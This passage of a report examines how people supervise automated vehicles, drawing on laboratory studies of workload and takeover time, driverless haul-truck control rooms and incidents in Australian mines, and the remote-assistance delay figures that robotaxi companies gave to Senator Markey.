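In a pool, most of this growth stops, because the supervisor must learn the situation from scratch on nearly every call, whatever the span. If 15 supervisors share 400 cars, a car's next request has a one in 15 chance of reaching the person who handled its last one.

The *switch cost* is the time and accuracy a person loses when turning from one unit or task to another. It matters most when calls are short. Ten three-minute calls an hour keep a supervisor busy 50% of the time, and so do 180 ten-second calls. If the supervisor also needs seven seconds per call to regain awareness of the situation, utilisation rises to 52% in the first case and 85% in the second.

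### Returning to an unfinished task

Psychologists often measure switch cost with two simple tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than five. People usually answer a fraction of a second more slowly when the task has just changed. A supervisor with 20 calls an hour would not notice a delay that short. Returning to a half-finished job is harder, because the person also has to remember what they were about to do.

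The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed a model called memory for goals, in which an intention fades while a person works on something else and then takes longer to retrieve. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, interrupted people who were solving a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. People took longer to resume the puzzle after long interruptions and after complex ones, and ordinary task switching could not explain the whole delay. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found the same in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute.

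Practice may not help. A 2017 paper by Altmann and Hambrick is titled *Practice increases procedural errors after task interruption*. A procedural error is skipping or repeating a step, such as never sending a drone the second half of an instruction.

A supervisor who finishes each request before taking the next has no interrupted task to resume, but other units have to wait. If a ten-second request arrives when the supervisor needs two more minutes on another unit, finishing first makes the new unit wait two minutes. Switching at once delays the first unit by ten seconds plus the time the supervisor takes to remember where they were. Switching gives less total waiting unless resuming takes nearly two minutes or the supervisor forgets a step. A few seconds' warning helps, since people resume faster when they can note where they are before turning away.

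### How long awareness takes to return

Most of the measurements come from people in the driver's seat. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments in which a self-driving car prompts its driver to take over. The average time from the prompt to the start of manual driving ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were generally faster in urgent situations and slower when absorbed in another task.

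Drivers can start steering before they know what is around them. According to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, studied 31 people preparing to leave a motorway and found that their awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. A company that reports only how fast its staff respond may therefore be rewarding them for acting too early.

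Regaining awareness is harder for remote supervisors because they see the scene only through cameras and a data link, which delay and narrow the view. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites a 2001 experiment in which people watching remotely by video were poor at working out where they were and at identifying objects. More video doesn't necessarily help. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) showed people driving videos with and without a rear view and found that their awareness was worse with it. In another of her experiments, people chose a response faster and more accurately when they saw all-round video in a headset instead of on a screen.

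A whole intervention lasts much longer than the first reaction. In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) cite an earlier experiment in which remote driving took an average of 161 seconds, and they doubt that an operator could keep monitoring other vehicles during that time. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) was slightly more hopeful and concluded that one person could control two semi-autonomous vehicles in dry or wooded terrain.

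### Four cars at the roadworks

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when several unfamiliar vehicles need help at once. The 23 participants, who had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation, guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars requested help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions.

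| Requests at once | Workload (20-point scale) | Straying from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

The last column adds up the average distance from the middle of the lane along the route. This total rose by a third between one request and three, so people guided each car less well and also kept the others waiting. The second request added more to the workload than the third or fourth, perhaps because it introduced switching between cars.

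Participants used three methods: drawing the car's path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow, and choosing among up to three paths that the car proposed. Average workload was 9.7 with drawing, 8.0 with points and 6.1 with proposed paths. People also missed far more requests with drawing once there were four cars, partly because each car needed at least ten drawings or three choices of path at the normal zoom level. With four cars, that meant 40 drawings in two minutes, or one every three seconds, compared with 12 choices, or one every ten seconds.

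When there were two or more requests, participants spent about 30% of their viewing time on a second car they had placed at the edge of the screen and only a few percent on the list of waiting requests. One participant asked for a display that would automatically switch to the most urgent car.

These results describe a short peak under good conditions, with no link delay and a simple road. They also come from beginners, who might improve with training. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, skilled operators scored 79 on a test of situation awareness, and beginners scored 72.

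### Too little to do

A supervisor can also fail because almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement. Long stretches of automated driving also make people sleepy, and *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* used 20 minutes of monotonous driving to recreate those conditions.

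Overtrust adds to the problem. When automation has been reliable, people check it less and may take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. Other operators hesitate to take over. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot tests in which remote operators listened to software holding a conversation and could take over whenever the conversation broke down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The developers attributed this partly to unfamiliarity with the system and added a message to tell the operator when to step in.

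*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, is the best direct evidence that supervisors do better with a moderate number of units. Twenty-four people watched three, five, seven or nine simulated cars for 15 minutes each and reported any that needed help. Someone else would deal with those cars, so the experiment measured only the watching. Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, people tended to micromanage and reported cars that were only waiting in traffic.

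That range is less certain than it looks. According to the paper's abstract, people can manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without significant loss, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes a considerable drop at nine. The trials were also far too short and busy to test boredom. Each car had a possible call for help about every ten minutes, or about 18 an hour for three cars. The problem with three cars was that people acted unnecessarily, which is almost the opposite of falling asleep at the screen.

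The range of five to seven cars also cannot be treated as equivalent to the 40% to 70% utilisation range mentioned earlier. Coventry University gives an average response time of 13 seconds, and at that speed, reporting every possible call from five to seven cars would take only 11% to 15% of an hour. The rest of the effort went into watching, which utilisation does not count.

Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate, and narrow this to two because they report that satisfaction peaked there. Their data appear to contradict that peak, because a lower score on their scale means more satisfaction, and the score was significantly higher with two requests than with one.

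### Messages and alerts

The most direct way to shorten the early steps is to tell the supervisor why the unit has stopped. In the Coventry experiment, each car displayed a short message, such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a timer showing how long it had been stationary. Bogg and Birrell (2026) report in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that people stepped in 92% of the time when the message requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Most stops did resolve themselves, so the 94% figure does not prove overtrust. But people who follow messages this closely will probably also follow incorrect ones.

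When the messages gave little information, participants judged by how long a car had been stopped. The longer it stood still, the more likely they were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions. Participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress, and some suggested a camera inside the car or regular updates. That seems a sensible fix, though Bogg and Birrell have not tested it.

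Bogg and Birrell tested an alert that people could read at a glance. When a car had been stationary for ten seconds, the frame around its video turned amber. Without the alert, people intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more problems. The researchers think the amber frame reassured people that the car was aware of its situation, which countered an urge to do something. Participants had indeed learned that amber meant a stop that was probably temporary.

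The experiment's design allows another explanation. Green meant that the car was moving, so a frame that stayed green beside a running timer looked like a fault, which was reasonable to report. The events without an alert also always came last for each car. Either way, the experiment shows that alerts affect behaviour, and that an alert that prevents needless interventions can also prevent needed ones.

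Alerts work better when the supervisor has time to use them. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people generally preferred an explanation 30 seconds before a critical situation and the request at 15 seconds, rather than both together. This finding is a preference, not a measured gain in safety, and the two-step alert requires a system that can predict the situation 30 seconds ahead. In the armoured-vehicle experiments, measured awareness was higher when cues used two channels at once than when they used one.

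A replay of the last few seconds could show how a unit got into difficulty, but neither Colley and colleagues nor Bogg and Birrell offered one, so its value in these tasks is unknown. A ten-second replay on each of 180 calls an hour would take up half the hour, so replays suit rare and complicated problems better than routine approvals.

### Plans, queues and shifts

There is better evidence for showing the unit's own plan. In the roadworks experiment, proposing paths led to the lowest workload, the fewest missed requests and the steadiest driving, and participants ranked it first. Choosing among three possible paths requires a person to understand the scene well enough to choose, but it takes less work than inventing a path. The advantage depends on the car offering at least one good path, as it always did in this experiment. Colley and colleagues recommend still letting people place points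 as a backup. They did not test whether people would notice if every proposed path was bad, the situation in which overtrust would do the most harm.

Putting all requests into one queue in order of priority has had mixed results. Neither Crandall and colleagues nor Lewis and colleagues found that choosing the next robot for people improved overall performance. In Crandall's experiment, it made the work feel lighter, but eight of the 12 participants liked that version least. Eight preferred suggestions they could ignore, and some said the suggestions drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed.

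Lewis and colleagues also timed how long people took to mark a victim on the map after selecting the robot that had found one, as a rough measure of situation awareness. This took 14.9 seconds without alarms and 17.6 with all alarms visible. With alarms, people noticed broken robots sooner but may have known less about the robot they turned to. In the second experiment, people who could see all the alarms needed 389 seconds in total, compared with 583 for those who had to take alarms in order of arrival. The second group also made more misplaced or duplicate marks, an average of 2 compared with 1.1. First come, first served looks like a poor choice if people have to follow a queue.

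Planners can also keep units from needing attention at the same time. Nickerson and Skiena calculate schedules, without testing human operators, for three hypothetical vehicles that need a remote driver at every roundabout. On a shared route, a planner can space the vehicles so that only one is in a roundabout at a time, which gives the operator some time to build up awareness before each roundabout. If traffic disrupts the spacing, vehicles that can pull over can wait their turn. Sending the vehicles along different routes can shorten the schedule, but the operator then has to switch between unrelated places.

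Of the remedies, limits on shift length and rotation between jobs have the least evidence from this kind of work. Trials lasted two minutes in the roadworks experiment, eight in Crandall's, and 15 in Lewis's and in Bogg and Birrell's, so they can't show how well a supervisor performs in the tenth hour of a shift. Mackworth's result suggests that people who only watch should rotate after about half an hour, but each person taking over then has to get to know the units. At 13 seconds per unit, this takes more than four minutes for 20 units. A pool of supervisors who only answer requests avoids most of this delay, because the person coming on duty has no particular units to learn.

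## Mining operations rooms: many trucks, several specialised controllers, 2008 to 2026

People have supervised driverless trucks in Western Australia's iron ore mines for more than a decade, usually in 12-hour shifts. Each controller typically supervises about 25 trucks, several times as many vehicles as people handled well in the laboratory. This works partly because a mine is a closed site where one system directs all the traffic, and partly because other people do much of the work.

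### From the pit to Perth

The mining company Rio Tinto launched its Mine of the Future programme in 2008. By October 2015 it was controlling 69 driverless trucks at three mines from Perth, over 1,200 kilometres away, according to ECD Online's *Rio Tinto deploys driverless trucks* (2015). In 2019 it expected to have about 130 by the end of the year, or 30% of its trucks, according to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*. By 2025 it had more than 360, about 84% of its fleet, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Both percentages imply a fleet of about 430, so the company seems to have replaced manned trucks without enlarging the fleet. In August 2026 the trade magazine MINE put the driverless share at more than 90%.

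Other companies did the same. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, counted 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The first control rooms were mostly at the mines, but companies have increasingly moved the controllers to distant operations centres.

Chirgwin's *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021) covers seven control rooms at four companies over six years. Chirgwin also worked for five months as a controller in a room that had moved from the mine to the city since an earlier visit. After the move, most crews still seemed short of people, although a city control centre could in principle pool controllers from several mines. Controllers also appeared to have lost some authority to make decisions, and many now drove for over half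 an hour before and after a 12-hour shift.

### Counting the controllers

The BBC reported the figure of 25 trucks per controller for Rio Tinto's centre in Perth. Workers at a Western Australian mine gave the same figure in *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023), which draws on 25 interviews held between January 2018 and February 2019. One worker spoke of 30 trucks.

Chirgwin (2022), in *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, studied ten controllers in a room that ran 100 driverless trucks. This figure is harder to interpret because the span was ten trucks per controller if all ten were on duty together, but 20 if they came from two shifts of five.

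The manufacturer Komatsu gives a much larger figure, promising in *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* that a single controller per shift can supervise the entire fleet. It says a manned truck running around the clock needs five operators. At BHP's South Flank mine, which has 41 driverless Komatsu trucks, that would mean about five controllers in place of 205 drivers, since the controller's post would also have to be covered around the clock.

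One person supervises far fewer machines when they are not haul trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one workstation that controls three automated drill rigs and another where one person supervises up to four bulldozers. The bulldozer operator makes the first push of each job by remote control. The bulldozer then repeats the push alone, but the operator has to reconnect after 12 passes. Operators trained with two bulldozers before working up to four. A haul truck doesn't need an operator to demonstrate its route, because the route is already in the system.

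### The rest of the crew

A truck driver did more than drive. If a rock lay in the road, the driver went round it, and if another truck had broken down, the driver took a different route. Drivers also slowed down for mud and reversed into position beside the excavator. When the drivers left, other people took over these small decisions. Job titles vary from mine to mine, and some companies call the controller a dispatcher, but Pascoe and Chirgwin describe roughly this division of the work:

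| Role | Main work with the trucks |
|---|---|
| Controller | Sets how much material goes from each excavator to each destination, monitors the trucks, redirects them after breakdowns |
| Builder | Draws and updates the lanes, junctions, dumping areas and speed zones on the digital map, takes some radio calls |
| In-field builder | Surveys changed areas and checks the map against the ground |
| Pit technician | Inspects and clears obstacles, switches stopped trucks to manual and drives them away |
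| Excavator operator | Marks where the next truck should stop, calls it in and sends it off when full |

The builder's job grew out of the controller's. As the driverless fleet grew at one mine, the controller had too much to do, so the company gave some of the tasks to a new builder. Chirgwin later listed 232 tasks involved in running a typical fleet. Controllers were still responsible for 52, builders for 13, and no other role for more than 17.

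One of Pascoe's interviewees described a crew with one controller and one builder for 25 trucks. The interviews don't give the number of people in the pit, so the last row of this table assumes one technician and one in-field builder.

| People counted | Number | Trucks per person |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 1 | 25 |
| Controller and builder | 2 | 12.5 |
| Controller, builder and two people in the pit | 4 | 6.3 |

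Counting all four people instead of only the controller cuts the span by three-quarters, but lowers the labour saving only from 96% to 85%. With drivers, the same 25 trucks would need 26 people on duty, including a controller. Automation removes 25 of those jobs if only the controller is counted, and 22 if all four people are. A company can therefore hire several more people to support the controller and still keep most of the labour saving.

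The table leaves out excavator operators, who were there before automation and spend only part of their time on the trucks. It therefore undercounts the people involved in supervising trucks, but including everyone on site would overcount them. Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine has more than 50 driverless trucks and about 400 workers on site at any time, or roughly eight per truck, but many of those workers do jobs that have little to do with supervising trucks.

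### Why one controller can have 25 trucks

Greater Nammuldi keeps its driverless trucks in a gated zone, away from the few trucks that still have drivers. When the BBC's reporter visited in a company car, its occupants had to log on to the traffic system before entering, and a controller confirmed by radio that the car was visible. The car had precise satellite positioning, and the system drew a virtual bubble around it. The driverless trucks slow down or stop to stay clear of such bubbles.

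The same system tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle. It gives each truck a path and shows the next stretch, called a permission line, on screens in the manned vehicles. A truck cannot move without a valid lane, so the controller doesn't have to guide trucks past each other at every junction and can leave most of them alone for most of the shift.

A driverless truck stops if its sensors detect an object, if it leaves its lane or if it loses the network. A harmless place to stop is easier to find in a mine than on a public road, because the next vehicle is often another driverless truck, which stops as well, and the usual result is lost production.

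The time lost to a stop can grow quickly, because driverless trucks wait behind a stopped truck until someone clears it or draws a lane around it, whereas a stopped loom does not block the loom next to it. Suppose ten trucks use the same ramp, with one starting up it every three minutes. If a truck stops on the ramp for 15 minutes, four others queue behind it, and together the five lose 45 minutes of work. If it stops for 30 minutes, all nine others queue, and the total loss is 165 minutes, nearly four times as much.

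The safety record looks good overall. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a study of BHP's Jimblebar mine in which the rate of truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its manned ones. A Rio Tinto manager told the BBC that productivity had risen by about 15%, partly because the trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes.

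Stopping when unsure works only if the truck can detect the problem. The trucks in Pascoe's study could not recognise potholes or wet roads, and drove over them at full speed unless someone had set a speed zone. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 incident summaries that the state regulator had published for 2010 to 2021, and in ten of them a truck lost its grip on a wet road. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* describes an empty truck sliding into the path of a loaded one during rain at Jimblebar in March 2019. Rain can make every road in a mine slippery at once, so a controller may need to slow the whole fleet. A controller in Perth relies on someone at the mine to report the conditions.

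### The controller's shift

Controllers told Pascoe that their work comes in bursts. One described "four hours flat out and then nothing". On another worker's shift, a scraper and two trucks broke down within a few hundred metres of each other on the same ramp.

The amount of work also depends on the shape of the pit, so two controllers with 25 trucks each may have very different workloads. Driverless trucks need more room to turn than manned ones, and some areas of the mine were dug when smaller, manned trucks worked there. The trucks needed little help in wide areas with short routes but got stuck in tight areas. In the early years, a builder could spend a whole 12-hour shift adjusting lanes and loading positions.

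Some of the controllers' workload has little to do with the trucks. Chirgwin found that companies kept giving controllers extra tasks, such as monitoring the weather and creek levels. All the controllers interviewed had to write shift reports by hand, even though the system could record much of the same information. Several who had worked with both kinds of fleet had expected automation to make their job easier, but found it increased their workload.

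Chirgwin saw controllers work up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole shift, often because nobody could replace them. Several fell asleep at their desks. Of 50 controllers interviewed, 38 reported health problems such as migraines, poor sleep and weight gain. Chirgwin did not establish that the work caused these problems, and long shifts in front of screens could contribute to some of them regardless of how many trucks a person supervised. Workers told Pascoe that people usually stay in these jobs for two or three years. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a shortage of controllers overloads those who remain, and some of them burn out and leave.

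None of these studies measured how controllers' performance changes with the number of trucks. Twenty-five trucks is common practice, but nobody has shown that it is a safe limit.

One near miss shows how a busy controller can become a safety problem. A worker at the top of a waste dump saw the system send a loaded truck away because the dump was full. The truck was about to go down a ramp where the speed limit was 42 kilometres an hour, which was too fast for a full load. The worker called the controller but could not get through in time, so he or she pressed an emergency stop button. Vehicles in the driverless zone carry these buttons so that people in the pit can stop trucks without waiting for the controller, but Pascoe also heard that some people are afraid to use them.

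### A wrong map and a failed network

The most common incidents in the 53 summaries involved manned vehicles. In 18 cases a manned vehicle crossed the path of a driverless truck, and in seven of those the two collided. Many people drive even on a closed site, and they need to know where the trucks will go next.

In August 2014 a controller on a night shift directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The junction and the loop were on the digital map, but nobody had marked them on the ground or told drivers about them. The driver of an oncoming water cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but did not realise in time that the truck would turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and detected the cart too late to stop. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries. In *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the state regulator,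 WorkSafe WA, blamed inadequate procedures for changing roads in the control system. Giving the controller fewer trucks to supervise would probably not have prevented the collision, because the instruction was valid but the map no longer matched the ground.

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a network fault in December 2019. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped, as designed. Two workers went to drive them away by hand. The system's safety bubbles around nearby light vehicles were still keeping the trucks from moving. Staff followed instructions to deactivate the light vehicles, which removed the bubbles, and the trucks started up again. One worker was entering the cab of the first truck when it moved, but braked and switched it to manual. The other was about to board the second truck and stepped out of its way.

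Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. In February 2019 a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when it lost its connection, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left the cab during a network failure and was on the way back when the connection returned. Mining Monthly reported that a truck then reversed into the excavator.

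In all three cases, the trucks stopped safely, and the danger came when they started again. A truck that has stopped for a missing signal may move as soon as the signal returns, so workers need to suspend the truck before they approach it. In the 2019 near miss, the workers had not noticed the lights that showed which mode the trucks were in. WorkSafe WA also found that the network had too little backup, and that earlier faults may have made the workers less alert to the danger.

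## Remote driving and remote assistance: how delay decides the job

Driverless mining trucks stop when they lose their radio link. Even a working link can cause trouble for a person driving a car remotely, because the picture on their screen is always slightly out of date. A delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving much harder, but it makes little difference to remote assistance, because the car's own system keeps driving.

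In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a guide to remote assistance that supplements the SAE J3016 definitions of remote driving and remote assistance. Aurora, which led that work, told Senator Markey that under the guide a remote assistant cannot do any of the driving, and the automated system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote staff against the guide, partly to check that they were assisting and not driving. Researchers often call both jobs teleoperation. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to a remote operator who either supports the automated driving functions or replaces them.

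### Two ways past a blocked lane

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane in front of a driverless car, which stops and sends a request.

A remote driver connects to the car, studies the video and takes control. The driver waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, steers round the van, returns to the lane and hands control back to the car. The driver can do nothing else during this time, and every steering command depends on the link.

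A remote assistant does much less. Motional, a robotaxi company whose remote staff work in Las Vegas, told Markey about a similar case. The car sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear. Waymo has published a video of a car waiting to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

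If each spell of remote driving takes 161 seconds, the average given earlier, one person working without a pause could deal with at most 22 blocked lanes an hour. If a remote assistant needs ten seconds for each, the maximum is 360.

Better software can also make the request unnecessary. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles. The cars have since become better at changing lanes, and the share is now about 6%. Motional did not give the number of interactions, so the total could have fallen by much more or much less than these percentages suggest.

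Tesla's remote operators may drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, but they can take control only when it is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

### Where the delay comes from

In remote driving, a camera captures the scene, a computer in the car compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to the control station, where another computer decodes it for the screen. The driver sees the picture and reacts. The command then travels back over the network, and the steering or brakes respond.

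Every step in getting video to a remote driver takes time. A camera that records 20 frames a second has a new picture only every 50 milliseconds. Compressing the video adds more delay, and a weak connection requires heavier compression. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites an average capacity of 3 to 8 megabits per second for remote driving over LTE, the fourth generation of mobile networks. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people reacted significantly more slowly when the video was heavily compressed. Compression can therefore make the video fit a weak connection, but the driver may lose some of the benefit by taking longer to recognise what is on the screen.

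The network may account for a fairly small part of the total delay. In one system from the Technical University of Munich, LTE added a median of 36 milliseconds compared with a wired connection, out of 150 to 200 milliseconds from camera to screen. In the simulator that Trautmannsheimer and her colleagues used, the video did not leave the computer, yet 413 milliseconds passed between a turn of the wheel and its effect on the screen before they added any network delay.

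Video usually takes longer to reach the driver than commands take to reach the car. In experiments over a real wireless network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 the other way. A remote driver has to cope with the total delay, and which direction is slower may not matter much. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise a 2006 experiment with ground robots in which the direction of the delay had no effect on the results.

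The car keeps moving during the delay, by a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Speed | 200 ms | 300 ms | 750 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.9 m | 1.3 m | 3.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.1 m | 1.7 m | 4.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 4.2 m | 10.4 m |
| 80 km/h | 4.4 m | 6.7 m | 16.7 m |

Delay adds to the driver's own reaction time. If a driver takes one second to brake for a child in the road, a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres in that second. For a remote driver, a delay of 300 milliseconds raises this to 18.1 metres, about one car length more.

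Delay also makes remote drivers oversteer. The driver turns the wheel, sees no change and turns it further. By the time the picture shows the first turn, the car has turned too far and the driver has to steer back. Going slower helps because the car strays less before the driver sees the error.

### How delay affects remote drivers

In 2019 Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator, with tasks that included parking, a double bend and a pylon course. An added delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds people drove clearly worse, especially on the pylon course, though they often coped when the task was simple or slow. The warning about 300 milliseconds from Markey's office rests on this study, which doesn't establish a boundary between safe and dangerous delays.

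The researchers also tried a delay that kept changing. It did not consistently make driving worse, though one might expect it to be harder to handle because a driver can learn to allow for a constant delay.

A later experiment with a mobile robot gave a similar range. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. Losses at shorter delays may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

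Trautmannsheimer and her colleagues tested delay in combination with poor video. Twenty-five people, with an average age of 27, each made five simulated drives past hazards such as a rolling box, a faulty level crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to the simulator's own delay of 413 milliseconds. With the longer delay, people changed steering direction more often. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Adding 300 milliseconds hardly changed average speed as long as the video was reasonably good.

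These results probably understate the harm from delay, because even the best condition had a delay well above the level at which Neumeier's drivers got worse. The researchers put more weight on heart rate, which rose by about 12 beats a minute with the longer delay. However, their results table shows the interval between heartbeats getting longer, which is hard to reconcile with a faster pulse.

On a real road, the steering mechanism also adds delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the network and the steering together took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a command, and judged the system safe only below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance a car at 50 km/h travels in 300. The judgement fits the simulator results, although the researchers did not test where the limit lies.

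### What the companies told Senator Markey

In early 2026 Markey asked seven companies about the delay between their vehicles and their remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures, where a dash means that it had none to report:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
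| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Motional's 300 milliseconds is the longest typical delay in the table, but Waymo's Philippine centres may have a longer round trip. Motional's delays in both directions total 380 milliseconds, while the Philippine centres' total is about 500 if Waymo's delay is the same each way. The companies may also have measured different things, since a figure for the network alone would leave out the time for processing video.

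Waymo's figures have led to an argument about how much physical distance matters. The company says it matters far less than distance through the network, and that its American centres, over 1,000 miles apart, have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the Philippine delay is two-thirds longer. Both have a point, because a signal in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only eight milliseconds, but a 12,000-kilometre route across the Pacific adds at least 60, which could explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

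In remote assistance, the person's thinking time matters much more than the network delay. Waymo told Markey that advice reaches the car on average "a matter of seconds" after the request, including the delay both ways. If the whole exchange takes six seconds, moving the person from the Philippines to the United States would save 0.2 seconds, or 3%. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h travels 25 metres in six seconds, so advice about moving traffic is out of date on arrival even over a link with no delay. The car therefore has to check the advice before acting.

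Tesla is the exception because its staff can drive the car remotely. It gave no delay figure, but its 10 mph limit offers some protection. At that speed, a total delay of half a second would add 2.2 metres to the distance the car travels while the operator reacts to a new obstacle. Tesla also says that the car checks the connection quality before accepting commands.

### Can the car refuse bad advice?

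Markey's office argues that a slow link could leave a car with wrong or outdated guidance in a dangerous situation, and singles out the worst-case delays at May Mobility and Zoox. The companies reply that they do not use remote assistance for emergencies. Waymo says its cars do all the braking and swerving needed to avoid a collision. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant had seen old video.

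The companies have the better argument on delay, because nobody could prevent a crash half a second away by reading a request and typing an answer, however fast the connection. Their claim that the car will refuse dangerous advice is weaker. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

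The office says a slow link or an assistant without an American driving licence may have contributed, but offers no evidence for either. A simpler explanation is that some advice is hard for a car to check. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist on a path the assistant suggests, but when the car requests help because its software can't confidently interpret a situation, it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. More capable software and better-trained assistants would help, but a faster network probably wouldn't.

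In a letter on 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate how companies use remote assistants. He accepted that the assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

### How a safe stop turns a deadline into a queue

Suppose two cars at 50 km/h each detect a problem 100 metres ahead and ask the same assistant for help at the same moment. Each will reach its problem in 7.2 seconds. If the assistant takes six seconds to answer each car, the first gets its answer just in time, but the second gets its answer after 12 seconds, which is too late. If both cars can stop safely, the second only waits six seconds longer than the first.

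If cars can stop safely and wait for help, a company needs only enough staff to keep the waits tolerable, rather than someone free whenever any car might need help. The mathematics of the weaving shed then applies. Safe stops also let staff handle requests as a pool. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, because the traffic clears or the software finds a solution.

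A lost connection can be handled in much the same way if the car can reach a safe place without help. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. If one of Waymo's centres fails, another takes over its work.

The danger of waiting for remote help depends on where the car stops. A minute's wait in a parking bay only delays the passenger. In a live freeway lane, drivers approaching at 65 miles an hour cover 29 metres every second, and each one has to notice the stopped car in time. Markey's office objects that the companies assume a car can leave the road without guidance. If the car needs advice to do so, the remote assistant again has to answer quickly, and a long queue for help would be most dangerous in that situation.

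If a Waymo car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the United States can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, with its wheels at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. By February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training. Moving 15 metres this way takes about 17 seconds. A delay of 250 milliseconds would hardly matter, because the car would move only 22 centimetres in that time and the employee does not steer continuously. But the tool would be of little use unless staff responded quickly, so they could not simply put these requests at the back of the queue.

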